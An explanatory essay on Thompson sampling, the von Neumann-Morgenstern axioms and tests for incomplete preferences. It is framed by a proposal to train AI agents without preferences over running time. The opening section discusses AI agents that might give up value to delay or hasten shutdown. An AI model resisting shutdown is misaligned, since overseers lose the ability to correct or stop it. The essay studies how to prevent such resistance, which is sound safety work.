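# Thompson sampling, incomplete preferences and whether AI agents must maximise expected utility

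## The disagreement and the concepts behind it

Thompson sampling is a method for acting under uncertainty. The agent draws one hypothesis about the world from its current beliefs, takes the action that is best if that hypothesis is true, and updates its beliefs based on the result. Jeunen (2025), in *Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling*, calls it a natural and widespread way for recommender systems to choose probabilistically what to show a user.

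Because the draw is random, the choice is random too. If such an agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one that it knows pays out with probability 0.6 and one whose payout rate it doesn't know, it will tend to choose the known machine on some rounds and the unknown one on others. By contrast, an agent in expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, ranks all its options and chooses one of the highest-ranked. The slot-machine player may therefore have what economists and philosophers call incomplete preferences, meaning that it neither prefers one machine to the other nor considers them equally good. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether this description fits.

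The disagreement surfaced in 2024, in the comments under a post by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley 2024) proposes training AI agents to have no preference about how long they run, so that they do not resist shutdown. An agent without such a preference has no reason to give anything up for more time or for less. The training pushes agents to vary their running time at random, and Thornley takes the random choice as a sign that the preference is absent. A commenter objected that random choice is not enough to show this. Thompson sampling is stochastic too, the commenter wrote, and is "indeed not vNM-rational" (it does not fit the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, set out below), but that does not make it the same as having incomplete preferences. Thornley replied that stochastic choice does suffice for a lack of preference in the relevant sense, because an agent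 with a preference would reliably choose the option it preferred. He added that, even without the word "preference", random choice between running times makes it easier to achieve his main aim of training an agent that will not give anything up to hasten or delay shutdown.

The reply does not quite meet the objection. The commenter was talking about incomplete preferences and Thornley about a lack of preference, but an agent with complete preferences can lack a preference between two things because it rates them exactly equal. Thornley's post draws this distinction, and the shutdown proposal depends on it. Suppose an agent has complete preferences and prefers one long run to another, as it must to be useful. Then it can be neutral between a given short run and at most one of those two long runs. A change in how good one run is would break exact equality, but the proposal needs the agent to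 stay neutral through such changes.

### The four axioms and what they deliver

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. One pull of the known machine is a lottery that gives the prize with probability 0.6 and nothing with probability 0.4. Write p ≽ q for "the agent weakly prefers p to q", meaning that it ranks p at least as high as q, and p ≻ q for strict preference, where p ≽ q holds and q ≽ p does not. Write αp + (1−α)r for the lottery that yields p with probability α and r otherwise. The von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) axioms are four conditions on the relation ≽:

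- Completeness: for any lotteries p and q, p ≽ q or q ≽ p, or both. The agent can compare everything with everything.
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, there are probabilities α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αp + (1−α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1−β)r. No outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it fails to wash out.
- Independence: for any p, q and r, and any α above 0 and up to 1, p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)r. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides does not change their order.

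The theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s is that a preference relation over lotteries satisfies all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u, giving each outcome x a number, such that

p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

The two sums are the expected utilities of p and q. The function u is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature scales.

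The theorem shows that an expected-utility formula can represent an agent's preferences exactly when they satisfy the axioms. It gives no reason why a person or machine should have such preferences, and someone with incomplete preferences falls outside its scope rather than refuting or defying it. Nor does it imply that the agent stores u anywhere or computes with it. Some people argue that rational agents ought to satisfy the axioms, or that sufficiently capable agents will come to. The best-known of these arguments rely on money pumps, which are sequences of individually acceptable trades that leave the agent worse off by its own standards, but they need premises that the theorem does not supply.

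The axioms also constrain only the relation ≽, which ranks options. Deriving behaviour from that ranking requires a further assumption, normally that the agent chooses one of its top-ranked options. Under that assumption, an agent can flip a coin between two options tied at the top without violating any axiom. Random choice is a problem when one option is strictly preferred. If p ≻ q, then independence (mixing p into both sides) gives p ≻ αp + (1−α)q for every α below 1, so a gamble between p and q is strictly worse than taking p. Stochastic choice alone therefore doesn't show that an agent is not vNM-rational. For Thompson sampling, one must also show that the options the agent randomises between are not tied, which takes some arithmetic about the two machines.

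### Ties, gaps and chocolate chips

An agent that strictly prefers neither p nor q is either indifferent between them or has a preferential gap between them. It is indifferent, written p ∼ q, when p ≽ q and q ≽ p both hold, and it has a preferential gap when neither holds. Completeness is the claim that there are no preferential gaps.

Ice cream illustrates the difference. Someone offered two identical cups of mint will be indifferent between them. If chocolate chips are added to one cup and the person likes chocolate, they will prefer that cup. The chips are a sweetening, meaning a change that produces a version of an option the agent prefers to the original. Offered mint or pistachio, the same person may have no preference, since one is fresh and the other rich, and they may still have none after the mint is sweetened with chips. The three flavours come from Thornley (2025), *Shutdownable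 Agents through POST-Agency*, a later statement of the shutdown proposal.

If preferences are transitive, an agent that is indifferent between p and q must prefer any sweetening of q to p, however slight the improvement. Suppose p ∼ q, and let q⁺ be a sweetening of q, so q⁺ ≻ q. Then q⁺ ≽ q and q ≽ p, which gives q⁺ ≽ p. If p ≽ q⁺ also held, then q ≽ p and p ≽ q⁺ would give q ≽ q⁺, which contradicts q⁺ ≻ q. So q⁺ ≻ p. The argument does not apply when there is a gap between p and q, because it needs q ≽ p, which a gap rules out. In numerical terms, no utility function can give pistachio the same value as both mint and mint choc chip while giving mint choc chip a higher value than mint.

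The test can rule out indifference but cannot establish it. If an agent still has no preference between two options after one is sweetened, then, given transitivity, it was not indifferent between them. But if a particular sweetening does produce a preference, the agent might still have had a narrow gap. Thornley's own example has a limit of this sort, since he would choose the pistachio if the mint had raisins in it.

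Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about completeness. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, thought it perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as a norm. For example, someone may prefer a cup of cocoa to a 75–25 lottery between coffee and tea, prefer the lottery when the odds are 25–75, and reasonably decline to name the exact odds at which the two balance. The theory survives without the axiom, although Aumann had to publish a correction to some of his theorems in 1964. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that preferences that satisfy the other standard axioms still have an expected-utility representation, but with a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent weakly prefers p to q when every function in the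 set gives p at least as high an expected value, and has a gap when some functions give p a higher expected value and others give q a higher one.

### From rankings to random choices

A ranking is not something anyone can observe. What an observer can record is how often an agent picks each option, and the standard object for this is a stochastic choice function, a table that gives, for every menu S and every option x, the probability P(x, S) that the agent chooses x from S. The probabilities in a menu add up to 1, and options outside the menu get 0. If the slot-machine player starts out thinking every payout rate equally likely, there is a 0.4 chance that the unknown rate exceeds 0.6, so the table for its first pull has 0.4 for the unknown machine and 0.6 for the known one. (The match with the payout rate is a coincidence of the numbers.)

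Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, point out that P(x, S) can be read as a relative frequency, counted over many choices from the same menu, or as the actual probability of a single choice, either because the agent is intrinsically random or because the modeller has only partial information about it. The frequency reading needs care when the agent learns, because its beliefs change after each pull. A tally over a hundred rounds then combines choices made under slightly different beliefs, so the entries in the table make sense only for a fixed state of belief.

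Such a table sometimes partly reveals what sort of ranking might lie behind it. One of Ok and Tserenjigmid's examples has the same structure as the ice cream example: the agent splits evenly between x and y, splits evenly between x and z, and always takes y over z. Random tie-breaking under a complete and transitive ranking can't produce this, because x would have to tie with both y and z while y ranks above z. Indecision about x is a much more natural explanation. In another of their examples, the agent takes x over y 99 times in 100. They find it more plausible that the agent prefers x and sometimes chooses y by mistake, though the choices are formally consistent with indifference and a biased coin. Their tests consider only whether a probability is positive, and they present them as necessary conditions, so passing them never establishes why the agent randomised. They also suggest that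 a person who knows what they like best may occasionally try something else as an experiment, a motive that fits a gambler with an untried machine rather well.

### Preference as behaviour and preference as a state of mind

Thornley's post lists several things that "preferring X to Y" might involve: a disposition to choose X, to feel happier at the prospect of X, to represent X as more rewarding, or to judge X better. He uses "preference" for the first of these, the disposition to choose. In the 2024 post, an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would *reliably* choose X over Y. The 2025 paper changes the word to *deterministically*, and an agent lacks a preference if and only if it would choose stochastically. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* (2026), which reports experiments on the proposal, keeps that definition and connects it to revealed preference theory,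 the tradition in economics that infers preferences from choices. Thornley says that he is using "preference" as a technical term and makes no claims about preference in the everyday sense.

On that definition, his reply to the commenter is trivially correct, because a Thompson sampler chooses stochastically between the two machines and so lacks a preference between them. But saying that it lacks a preference then tells us very little about it. A sampler that is nearly certain the unknown machine is worse, and pulls it once in a thousand rounds, lacks a preference in the same sense as one that splits its pulls evenly. The lopsided case might have counted as a preference if the definition had said "reliably" instead of "deterministically".

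Preference can also mean a state of mind, or a goal that someone could write down. The slot-machine player's goal is to collect payouts, and if it knew both machines' payout rates, it would choose the higher one every time. That goal is complete, and the randomness comes from how the player deals with not knowing the rates. This seems to be what the commenter had in mind, and a blog post from a decade earlier, *Objections to the VNM utility theorem, part 2* (2013), makes a similar distinction between not caring which of two outcomes one gets and not knowing enough to tell which one prefers. Someone in either position may pick at random, and an observer may see no difference. Thornley accepts that some gaps depend on this kind of uncertainty but denies that all do, since a person can know everything about two flavours of ice cream and still be unable to decide between them. That seems right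 about ice cream, but information would settle the choice between the slot machines.

People who define preference by behaviour can still disagree about which behaviour counts. John Wentworth, who has written on incomplete preferences in agents, treats an agent as lacking a preference between two options when it would not trade one for the other and sticks with whichever it already holds. By that definition, an agent that keeps switching between two machines is not displaying a lack of preference. Thornley objects to this definition because some sets of options may have no obvious status quo to stick with.

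A good part of the 2024 exchange is therefore about the meaning of a word, but not all of it. In a footnote, Thornley considers the worry that randomness in present-day neural networks is only "skin-deep": the network computes a set of probabilities deterministically, and chance enters only when a separate procedure samples an action. His first answer, which he concedes is dissatisfying, is that the definition applies however the randomness arises. The prediction that matters for shutdown concerns a different choice, namely whether an agent that picks at random between running times will also refuse to give anything up to change the odds between them. He thinks it will, because training would also instil a further principle about sensible action under uncertainty. The definition alone does not establish this, and a Thompson sampler is a good reason for caution, because it picks at random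 between machines even though it is designed to favour whichever pays more.

Calculation can therefore settle whether the sampler's choices break the vNM axioms once ties are set aside. If they do, the next step is to judge whether incomplete preferences describe those choices better than the alternatives do, using a sense of "preference" fixed in advance. The last question is what either answer implies for AI agents, both those that people train to choose at random and the advanced ones that, according to a familiar argument, must end up maximising expected utility.

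## What Thompson sampling does and how it departs from expected utility

### The algorithm

In the simplest setting, each machine either pays or doesn't, and machine i has a fixed but unknown payout rate θᵢ. The agent's belief about that rate is a Beta distribution, a curve over the interval from 0 to 1 with parameters α and β. The density at θ is proportional to θ^(α−1)(1−θ)^(β−1), the mean is α/(α+β), and the curve gets narrower as α+β grows. Beta(1,1) is flat, so every rate is equally likely under it. Beta distributions are convenient because the agent can update them by counting. By Bayes' rule, Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α+1, β) after a payout and Beta(α, β+1) after a failure.

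Each round of Thompson sampling then has three steps:

1. For every machine, draw one rate at random from the current Beta distribution.
2. Pull the machine whose drawn rate is highest.
3. Add 1 to that machine's α if it paid and to its β if it didn't. Leave the other machines' parameters alone.

In step 1, the agent draws a plausible payout rate for each machine, not a plausible result of the next pull. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) warn in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* against confusing the two, a common mistake.

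The probability that a machine wins step 2 equals the probability the agent assigns to its being the best one, so the choice is random but far from uniform. In one of the tutorial's examples, one machine has paid out 600 times in 1,000 pulls, another 400 times in 1,000, and a third 2 times in 5. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The last two have both paid out on 40 per cent of pulls, but only the one with five pulls still has a real chance of being the best.

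William Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, proposed the method in 1933 as a way of dividing patients between two treatments while the evidence about them was still coming in. He argued that there can be no objection to using data, "however meagre", to guide action that can't wait for more (quoted in Jacko, 2019, *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*). Researchers mostly ignored the idea until experiments published around 2010 showed how well it performed, though several rediscovered it independently in the meantime.

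### What the regret bounds guarantee

The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected reward that an agent loses by not pulling the best machine every time. Let μᵢ be the true rate of machine i, and let machine 1 be the best. Then Δᵢ = μ₁ − μᵢ is the average reward lost each time the agent pulls machine i instead of machine 1. The expected regret over T pulls is the sum of Δᵢ times the expected number of pulls of machine i.

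Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved that with N machines, and for any ε above 0 and up to 1,

E[R(T)] ≤ (1+ε) Σᵢ≥₂ Δᵢ ln T / d(μᵢ, μ₁) + O(N/ε²),

where d(μᵢ, μ₁) = μᵢ ln(μᵢ/μ₁) + (1−μᵢ) ln((1−μᵢ)/(1−μ₁)) measures how easily data can tell the two rates apart. The O(·) term stays bounded as T grows, but its size depends on the rates. Take two machines with true rates of 0.6 and 0.4, both unknown to the agent. Then d is about 0.081 and, leaving ε aside, the leading term is about 2.47 ln T. Over 10,000 pulls that comes to roughly 23 lost payouts, or 114 pulls of the worse machine.

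Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1985 that no algorithm that performs well for every set of rates can improve on that leading term in the long run. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) gave the first logarithmic bound for Thompson sampling, and *Thompson Sampling* (Kaufmann, Korda and Munos, 2012) was the first to match the Lai–Robbins rate with a finite-time analysis. Agrawal and Goyal's 2012 paper also shows that expected regret is at most of order √(NT ln T), with a constant that doesn't depend on the rates. No algorithm can guarantee better than order √(NT).

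The theorems assume that the rates stay fixed, that pulls are independent, that the agent sees each result immediately and that it starts from Beta(1,1) for every machine. The guarantee holds even if that flat prior is a poor match for how the rates arose. Rewards can also fall between 0 and 1. In *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), an agent that receives a reward r flips a coin that lands heads with probability r, then records heads as a payout and tails as a failure.

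Upper-confidence-bound algorithms also achieve logarithmic regret, and they use no randomness except to break ties. They give each machine an optimistic estimate and pull the machine with the highest one. One Bayesian version reaches the Lai–Robbins rate. The results for Thompson sampling are therefore not a defence of choosing at random. They show that its total losses grow slowly, but many of its individual choices may still be worse than an available alternative, and some plainly are when few pulls are left.

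### One pull, and why mixtures don't help

In the earlier example, the known machine pays with probability 0.6 and the other machine's rate is unknown. With a flat prior on that rate, Thompson sampling has a 0.4 probability of choosing the unknown machine first, whether one pull remains or a million, because none of its three steps depends on the number of pulls left.

Suppose there is just one pull. The unknown machine pays with probability 0.5, the mean of the flat prior. Thompson sampling therefore earns 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56 on average, against 0.60 for pulling the known machine.

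No mixture could have done better than 0.60, and the reason is general. Write U(p) = Σ p(x)u(x) for the expected utility of a lottery p. For any mixture of p and q,

U(αp + (1−α)q) = Σ [αp(x) + (1−α)q(x)] u(x) = αU(p) + (1−α)U(q).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of U(p) and U(q), so it can't exceed the larger of them. If α is strictly between 0 and 1, the average equals the larger only when U(p) = U(q). An expected utility maximiser therefore randomises only between options that tie for best. The proof assumes that randomising changes nothing else, which would be false if, for example, an opponent were trying to predict the agent.

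Attitudes to risk don't justify the random choice either. A single pull has only two outcomes, the prize or nothing, so any utility function that assigns more utility to the prize than to nothing gives the 0.6 machine a higher expected utility than a 0.5 chance of the prize.

### The best plan for a fixed number of pulls

With more than one pull left, the unknown machine has something extra to offer, because what the agent learns now can improve its later choices. To weigh this exactly, one works backwards from the last pull, a method called backward induction. Let Vₙ(s, f) be the highest expected number of payouts with n pulls left, after the unknown machine has paid s times and failed f times, and let p = (s+1)/(s+f+2) be its current chance of paying. Then V₀ = 0 and

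Vₙ(s, f) = max { 0.6 + Vₙ₋₁(s, f), p + p·Vₙ₋₁(s+1, f) + (1−p)·Vₙ₋₁(s, f+1) }.

The left-hand entry is the value of pulling the known machine now, which leaves beliefs unchanged. The right-hand entry is the value of pulling the unknown one.

With one pull left, V₁ is the larger of 0.6 and p. That gives 0.6 with no evidence or after one failure, 2/3 after one payout, 0.75 after two payouts and 0.8 after three. After one payout and one failure, the unknown machine's p is 0.5, so V₁ is also 0.6. After two payouts and one failure, p is exactly 0.6, so the two machines tie.

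With two pulls left and no evidence, starting with the unknown machine is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.133, less than the 1.2 from pulling the known machine twice.

With three plays left, suppose the agent tries the unknown machine first. If it pays out, the remaining two plays are worth V₂(1,0) = 2/3 + 2/3 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1.367. If it fails, the agent does best to switch to the known machine, and the remaining two plays are worth 1.2. Starting with the unknown machine is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.367 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.783, slightly less than the 1.8 expected from playing the known machine three times.

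With four left, two successive payouts would give the agent V₂(2,0) = 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 1.5, while a payout followed by a failure would give it V₂(1,1) = 1.2. So V₃(1,0) = 2/3 + 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 1.2 = 2.067. An initial failure leaves V₃(0,1) = 1.8. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.067 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 2.433, which this time is higher than the known machine's total.

| Pulls left | Known machine first | Unknown machine first | Thompson sampling's chance of pulling the unknown machine first |
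|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 1.133 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.800 | 1.783 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.400 | 2.433 | 0.4 |

The best plan for four pulls is to pull the unknown machine until it fails once, then switch to the known one for the remaining pulls. If that failure comes on the third pull, both machines are equally good for the last pull. Starting with the unknown machine remains optimal with more than four pulls, because an agent that planned to start with the known machine could move that pull to the end and lose nothing.

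So Thompson sampling tries the unknown machine too often when there are three pulls or fewer, and starts with it too rarely when there are four or more. Replacing the maximum in the recursion with Thompson sampling's choice probabilities shows that it earns 2.325 on average over four pulls, less than the 2.4 from always playing the known machine. Over long runs it earns more than the known machine, which averages 0.6 per pull. Thompson sampling's average approaches 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, which is what an agent told the unknown rate in advance would average, since the rates above 0.6 average 0.8.

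This version of the problem, with one known machine and a fixed number of pulls, has had an exact solution since 1956, according to the history in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015). The textbook view is that an exact plan for several unknown machines takes too much computation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, calls the computation intractable and puts the number of possible belief states at order h²ⁿ for h pulls and n machines. Jacko thinks people overstate the difficulty for two machines. His software found the best first action for up to 4,440 pulls on a computer with about 32 gigabytes of memory. The computation required is therefore a decent reason for using Thompson sampling on large problems, but not on a four-pull problem that can be solved on a sheet of paper.

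### Which axiom fails depends on how choices become preferences

The arithmetic seems to support the 2024 commenter's claim that Thompson sampling is not vNM-rational, but the claim depends on two further assumptions. The axioms apply only to rankings, and Thompson sampling is a policy, a rule that turns beliefs into choice probabilities, so one has to specify how its choices reveal a ranking before saying that it breaks an axiom. One also has to treat the unknown machine as a lottery, although its 0.5 comes from the agent's beliefs and the theorem starts with probabilities already given.

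Suppose both steps are allowed, and take the case with one pull left. One natural rule is that any option the agent sometimes chooses must rank at least as high as everything else on the menu. The agent sometimes chooses each machine, so the rule implies that they tie, which violates no axiom by itself. If the known machine pays 0.7 instead of 0.6, Thompson sampling still picks the unknown machine with probability 0.3, so those two tie as well. If ties are transitive, the 0.6 machine must then tie with the 0.7 machine. But Thompson sampling always takes the 0.7 machine when the choice is between those two, so transitivity fails under this rule.

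On a second reading, random choice means that the agent weakly prefers neither machine to the other. Completeness then fails, and whether the remaining axioms hold depends on whether a ranking with gaps can reproduce all of the sampler's choices. On a third reading, the ranking comes from the agent's goal of collecting payouts. That ranking satisfies all four axioms, but the separate assumption that the agent chooses the option it ranks highest fails. The choice probabilities are the same on all three readings, so they can't be used to determine which one is right.

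### Single choices, whole policies and the goal

The verdict also depends on what one is judging. Among single choices, the last pull is the clearest case, because Thompson sampling picks a worse lottery with probability 0.4. Earlier choices are harder to judge in isolation because pulling the unknown machine also provides information, so pulling it is a mistake with three pulls left but correct with four.

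Together with the agent's prior, a policy determines a probability for each possible total of payouts, so the whole policy can be judged as a single lottery. If all the random numbers that Thompson sampling could need were drawn before the first pull, the result would be a deterministic plan. Thompson sampling is therefore a mixture of deterministic plans, and because expected utility is linear in probabilities, it can't beat the best of them. Jacko makes this point about individual steps, where a random combination of two actions is optimal only if both actions are. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, reach the same result for an agent that maximises discounted reward, meaning that later payouts count for less. The agent's objective at each step is linear in the choice probabilities, so an optimal policy can always put all the probability on one machine.

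Thompson sampling also departs from the optimal plan in ways unrelated to chance. Russo and colleagues describe a problem in which exactly one of k actions pays off, and a further action, which is never the best, yields a reward that reveals which one it is. An optimal agent would take the revealing action straight away. Thompson sampling never takes it, because it only takes actions that are best under some hypothesis, so it rules out the other actions one at a time. Its exploration is a by-product of matching choice probabilities to beliefs and involves no calculation of the value of information, though it works very well in many problems.

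Using Thompson sampling can still be rational. Someone who must pick a policy for a long run, and whose only alternative is to always pull the machine with the higher current expected rate, is choosing between two lotteries. In the running example, that alternative never leaves the known machine, so Thompson sampling has the higher expected total once the run is long enough. An expected utility maximiser who cares about total payouts would choose Thompson sampling, without randomising that choice. If the optimal plan were also available and just as easy to use, they would choose that instead. A policy can therefore be a good choice for a vNM-rational designer even though the agent running it makes choices that a vNM-rational agent in its place would not.

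Thompson sampling has the same goal as expected utility maximisation. Russo and colleagues describe the reward function in their general version of the algorithm as a known function that "represents the agent's preferences". At every step the agent draws a hypothesis and takes the action with the highest expected reward under it, so it maximises expected utility conditional on that hypothesis. It departs from expected utility maximisation by acting on one drawn hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them.

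Qu and colleagues offer what looks like a way to restore optimality to the choices themselves. They show that, with two machines, Thompson sampling's expected reward on the next pull is the value x that minimises

(E[max(θ₁, θ₂)] − x)² + νx,

where ν is the covariance between θ₁ − θ₂ and the sign of that difference. It is large when the agent is unsure which machine is better and the stakes are high. In the running example, E[max(θ₁, θ₂)] is 0.68 and ν is 0.24, so the minimum is at x = 0.68 − 0.12 = 0.56, exactly as it should be.

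Almost any way of mixing two machines with different expected rates can be written in the same form with a suitable ν, so this result is easy to overrate. It is interesting because Thompson sampling's ν measures uncertainty. The objective is not the expected utility of the next payout, because it is quadratic in the choice probabilities and expected utility would have to be linear in them. The objective doesn't single out Thompson sampling's probabilities either. The policy that minimises the total of squared expected regret over an endless run also randomises here, but by Qu and colleagues' formula it would pull the unknown machine first with probability 0.08/0.10 = 0.8, twice as often as Thompson sampling would.

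### How the randomness fades

The 0.4 applies only to the first pull. After the unknown machine has paid s times in m pulls, the probability that Thompson sampling chooses it equals the probability that its payout rate exceeds 0.6. With a flat prior, this is the chance of getting at most s heads in m + 1 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6.

| Record of the unknown machine | Probability of pulling it next |
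|---|---|
| No pulls yet | 0.40 |
| 1 payout in 1 pull | 0.64 |
| 0 payouts in 1 pull | 0.16 |
| 8 payouts in 10 pulls | 0.88 |
| 6 payouts in 10 pulls | 0.47 |
| 4 payouts in 10 pulls | 0.10 |
| 80 payouts in 100 pulls | above 0.999 |
| 40 payouts in 100 pulls | below 0.001 |

Russo and colleagues simulated the same process 10,000 times, for 1,000 pulls each, with three machines whose true rates were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. In the vast majority of runs, Thompson sampling was choosing the best machine by the end. A greedy agent, which always pulls the machine with the highest expected rate, sometimes settled permanently on a worse one.

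The fading is slower when the unknown machine is the worse of the two. A sampler that pulls it with probability 0.1 waits ten rounds on average for new evidence about it, and its beliefs don't change in the meantime because pulling the known machine gives it no information. The probability never reaches zero, because a Beta distribution leaves some chance of every rate between 0 and 1. The optimal four-pull plan, by contrast, drops the unknown machine if the first pull fails, when there is still a 0.16 chance that it is the better one. An agent that maximises discounted reward eventually settles on one machine even when there is no final pull, and Qu and colleagues cite a 1974 proof by Michael Rothschild that it may settle on the wrong one.

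The randomness never fades if the unknown machine's true rate is exactly 0.6. More data won't push the probability towards 0 or 1, so the sampler keeps switching between the machines indefinitely. But the two machines are then equally good, and an expected utility maximiser who knew both rates could also switch between them freely.

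## Whether incomplete preferences can reproduce the choices

One interpretation of Thompson sampling's random choices is that the agent weakly prefers neither machine to the other, so its preferences are incomplete by definition. That doesn't show that a single incomplete ranking would produce the rest of the agent's behaviour, such as what it does when a third machine is available or when one machine gets slightly better. Comparing its choices across these cases requires holding its beliefs fixed, which is easiest at the first pull, when every unknown rate has a flat prior.

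### Three reasons a fixed ranking might give random choices

Ok and Tserenjigmid ask whether a person with one unchanging ranking could have produced a given table of choice probabilities. They consider three reasons such a person might randomise, and give an exact test for each.

A table is "induced by indifference" if there is a complete and transitive ranking such that P(x, S), the probability of choosing x from the menu S, is above zero exactly when x ranks at least as high as everything else in S. This means the person always chooses a top-ranked option and randomises only among ties.

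A table is "induced by lack of strict preference" if there is a transitive, possibly incomplete ranking such that P(x, S) is above zero exactly when x is maximal in S, meaning that the person strictly prefers nothing else in S to x. A maximal option may be incomparable with some of the other options in S, so it needn't be at least as good as all of them.

If someone chooses at random between x and y, an observer can't tell from that pair alone whether the two are tied or there is a gap between them. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argued that choices can still distinguish the two cases, and Ok and Tserenjigmid use their method. Two options count as tied only if each beats every other option that its rival beats and loses to every other option that its rival loses to. Otherwise there is a gap. The ice cream test uses the same idea. Mint choc chip beats mint but doesn't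 beat pistachio, so mint and pistachio can't be tied. Under this rule, at most one ranking fits a given table.

A table is "compatible with experimentation" if the person has a complete and transitive ranking but sometimes tries options that rank below the best. Ok and Tserenjigmid impose three conditions for this. First, the options that the person picks most often from a menu must be among the best in it. Second, the person must never pick a lower-ranked option more often than a higher-ranked one from the same menu. Third, if the person picks x more often than y from every menu where y has any chance of being picked, x must rank above y.

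For the tests based on indifference and incompleteness, three axioms do the work:

- Stochastic Chernoff axiom: if x has a positive probability in a menu, it has a positive probability in every smaller menu that still contains it.
- Stochastic β-axiom: x has a positive probability in a menu if it sometimes wins a two-way choice against *some* option that has a positive probability there.
- Stochastic Condorcet axiom: x has a positive probability in a menu if it sometimes wins a two-way choice against *every* option that has a positive probability there.

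Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that a table is induced by indifference if and only if it satisfies the Chernoff and β axioms, and by lack of strict preference if and only if it satisfies the Chernoff and Condorcet axioms. The Condorcet axiom is weaker than the β-axiom, so every table induced by indifference is also induced by lack of strict preference. The proofs are short. They replace the table with a list of the options that have positive probability in each menu, then apply older theorems about non-random choice.

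The experimentation test uses two relations between options. The first, x R y, means that there is a menu containing both from which the agent picks x more often than y, or picks x at least as often as anything else. The second, x ≫ y, means that the agent picks x more often than y from every menu that contains both and from which it picks y with positive probability. The table is compatible with experimentation if and only if there is no chain x R … R y for which y ≫ x.

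The tests for indifference and incompleteness depend only on whether each probability is positive, so any table with no zeros passes both. Someone can also have several motives for randomising at once. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) trace deliberate randomisation in their experiments to indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences.

### Two known machines and an unknown one

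The following table shows what Thompson sampling does on the first pull for a machine known to pay with probability 0.61, one known to pay with probability 0.60, and the machine with the unknown rate.

| Menu | 0.61 machine | 0.60 machine | Unknown machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 and 0.60 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 0.61 and unknown | 0.61 | – | 0.39 |
| 0.60 and unknown | – | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.61 | 0 | 0.39 |

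The choices satisfy the Chernoff axiom. The agent sometimes picks the 0.61 machine from the full menu and sometimes the unknown one, and each also has a positive probability of being picked from every pair that includes it.

The choices violate the β-axiom. When offered only the 0.60 machine and the unknown machine, the agent chooses the 0.60 machine 60 per cent of the time. It chooses the unknown machine from the full menu 39 per cent of the time, so the axiom requires it to choose the 0.60 machine from that menu at least sometimes. It never does, because the 0.61 machine is better than the 0.60 machine whatever rate the agent draws for the unknown machine. So no complete and transitive ranking with random tie-breaking fits the table.

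The Condorcet axiom holds. It would require the 0.60 machine to be chosen sometimes from the full menu only if that machine were sometimes chosen over each of the others in a menu of two, and it is never chosen over the 0.61 machine. Menus of two can't violate either axiom, so no other menus need checking.

Thompson sampling therefore passes the incompleteness test here. The ranking that fits its choices puts the 0.61 machine above the 0.60 machine, with a gap between the unknown machine and each of them. These are gaps rather than ties because the agent always chooses the 0.61 machine over the 0.60 machine but doesn't always choose the unknown machine over the 0.60 machine. The extra percentage point is a sweetening that doesn't create a preference over the unknown machine.

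The table also passes the experimentation test. The 0.60 machine and the unknown machine stand in R to each other, since the agent picks the 0.60 machine more often from the pair and the unknown machine more often from the full menu. The 0.61 machine stands in R to both, and neither stands in R to it. Because ≫ runs only from the 0.61 machine to the others, no chain conflicts with it. The only ranking that satisfies the three conditions puts the 0.61 machine first and the other two equal. They must be equal because the agent couldn't pick the unknown machine more often from the full menu if it ranked lower, and couldn't pick the 0.60 machine more often from the pair if the unknown machine ranked higher.

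That ranking is an odd description of a gambler who wants payouts, because the agent believes the 0.60 machine is more likely to pay on the next pull than the unknown machine (0.60 against 0.50). The mismatch can also be worse than a false tie. If the unknown machine has paid out on its only pull so far, it pays next with probability 2/3, so a known machine at 0.69 is the better bet for a single pull. Thompson sampling still picks the unknown machine with probability 1 − 0.69², or about 0.52. The experimentation test treats the most frequent choice as the favourite, so it would rank the unknown machine above the better bet.

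### Why passing the incompleteness test proves little

The result for the three machines holds more generally if the payout rates are independent, the agent has a Beta belief about each unknown rate, and the known rates lie strictly between 0 and 1. The agent picks each unknown machine with positive probability from any menu that includes it, because that machine might be the best. Among the known machines, the agent can pick only the best on the menu, because the others have a lower rate on every draw. A known machine that the agent never picks from a menu therefore always loses to one that it sometimes picks, which is enough for the Condorcet axiom. The Chernoff axiom holds because removing machines from a menu never lowers the probability of picking any that remain.

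So with independent machines, Thompson sampling always passes. If at least two known machines have different rates, the ranking that fits always orders the known machines by their rates and has a preferential gap between each unknown machine and every known one.

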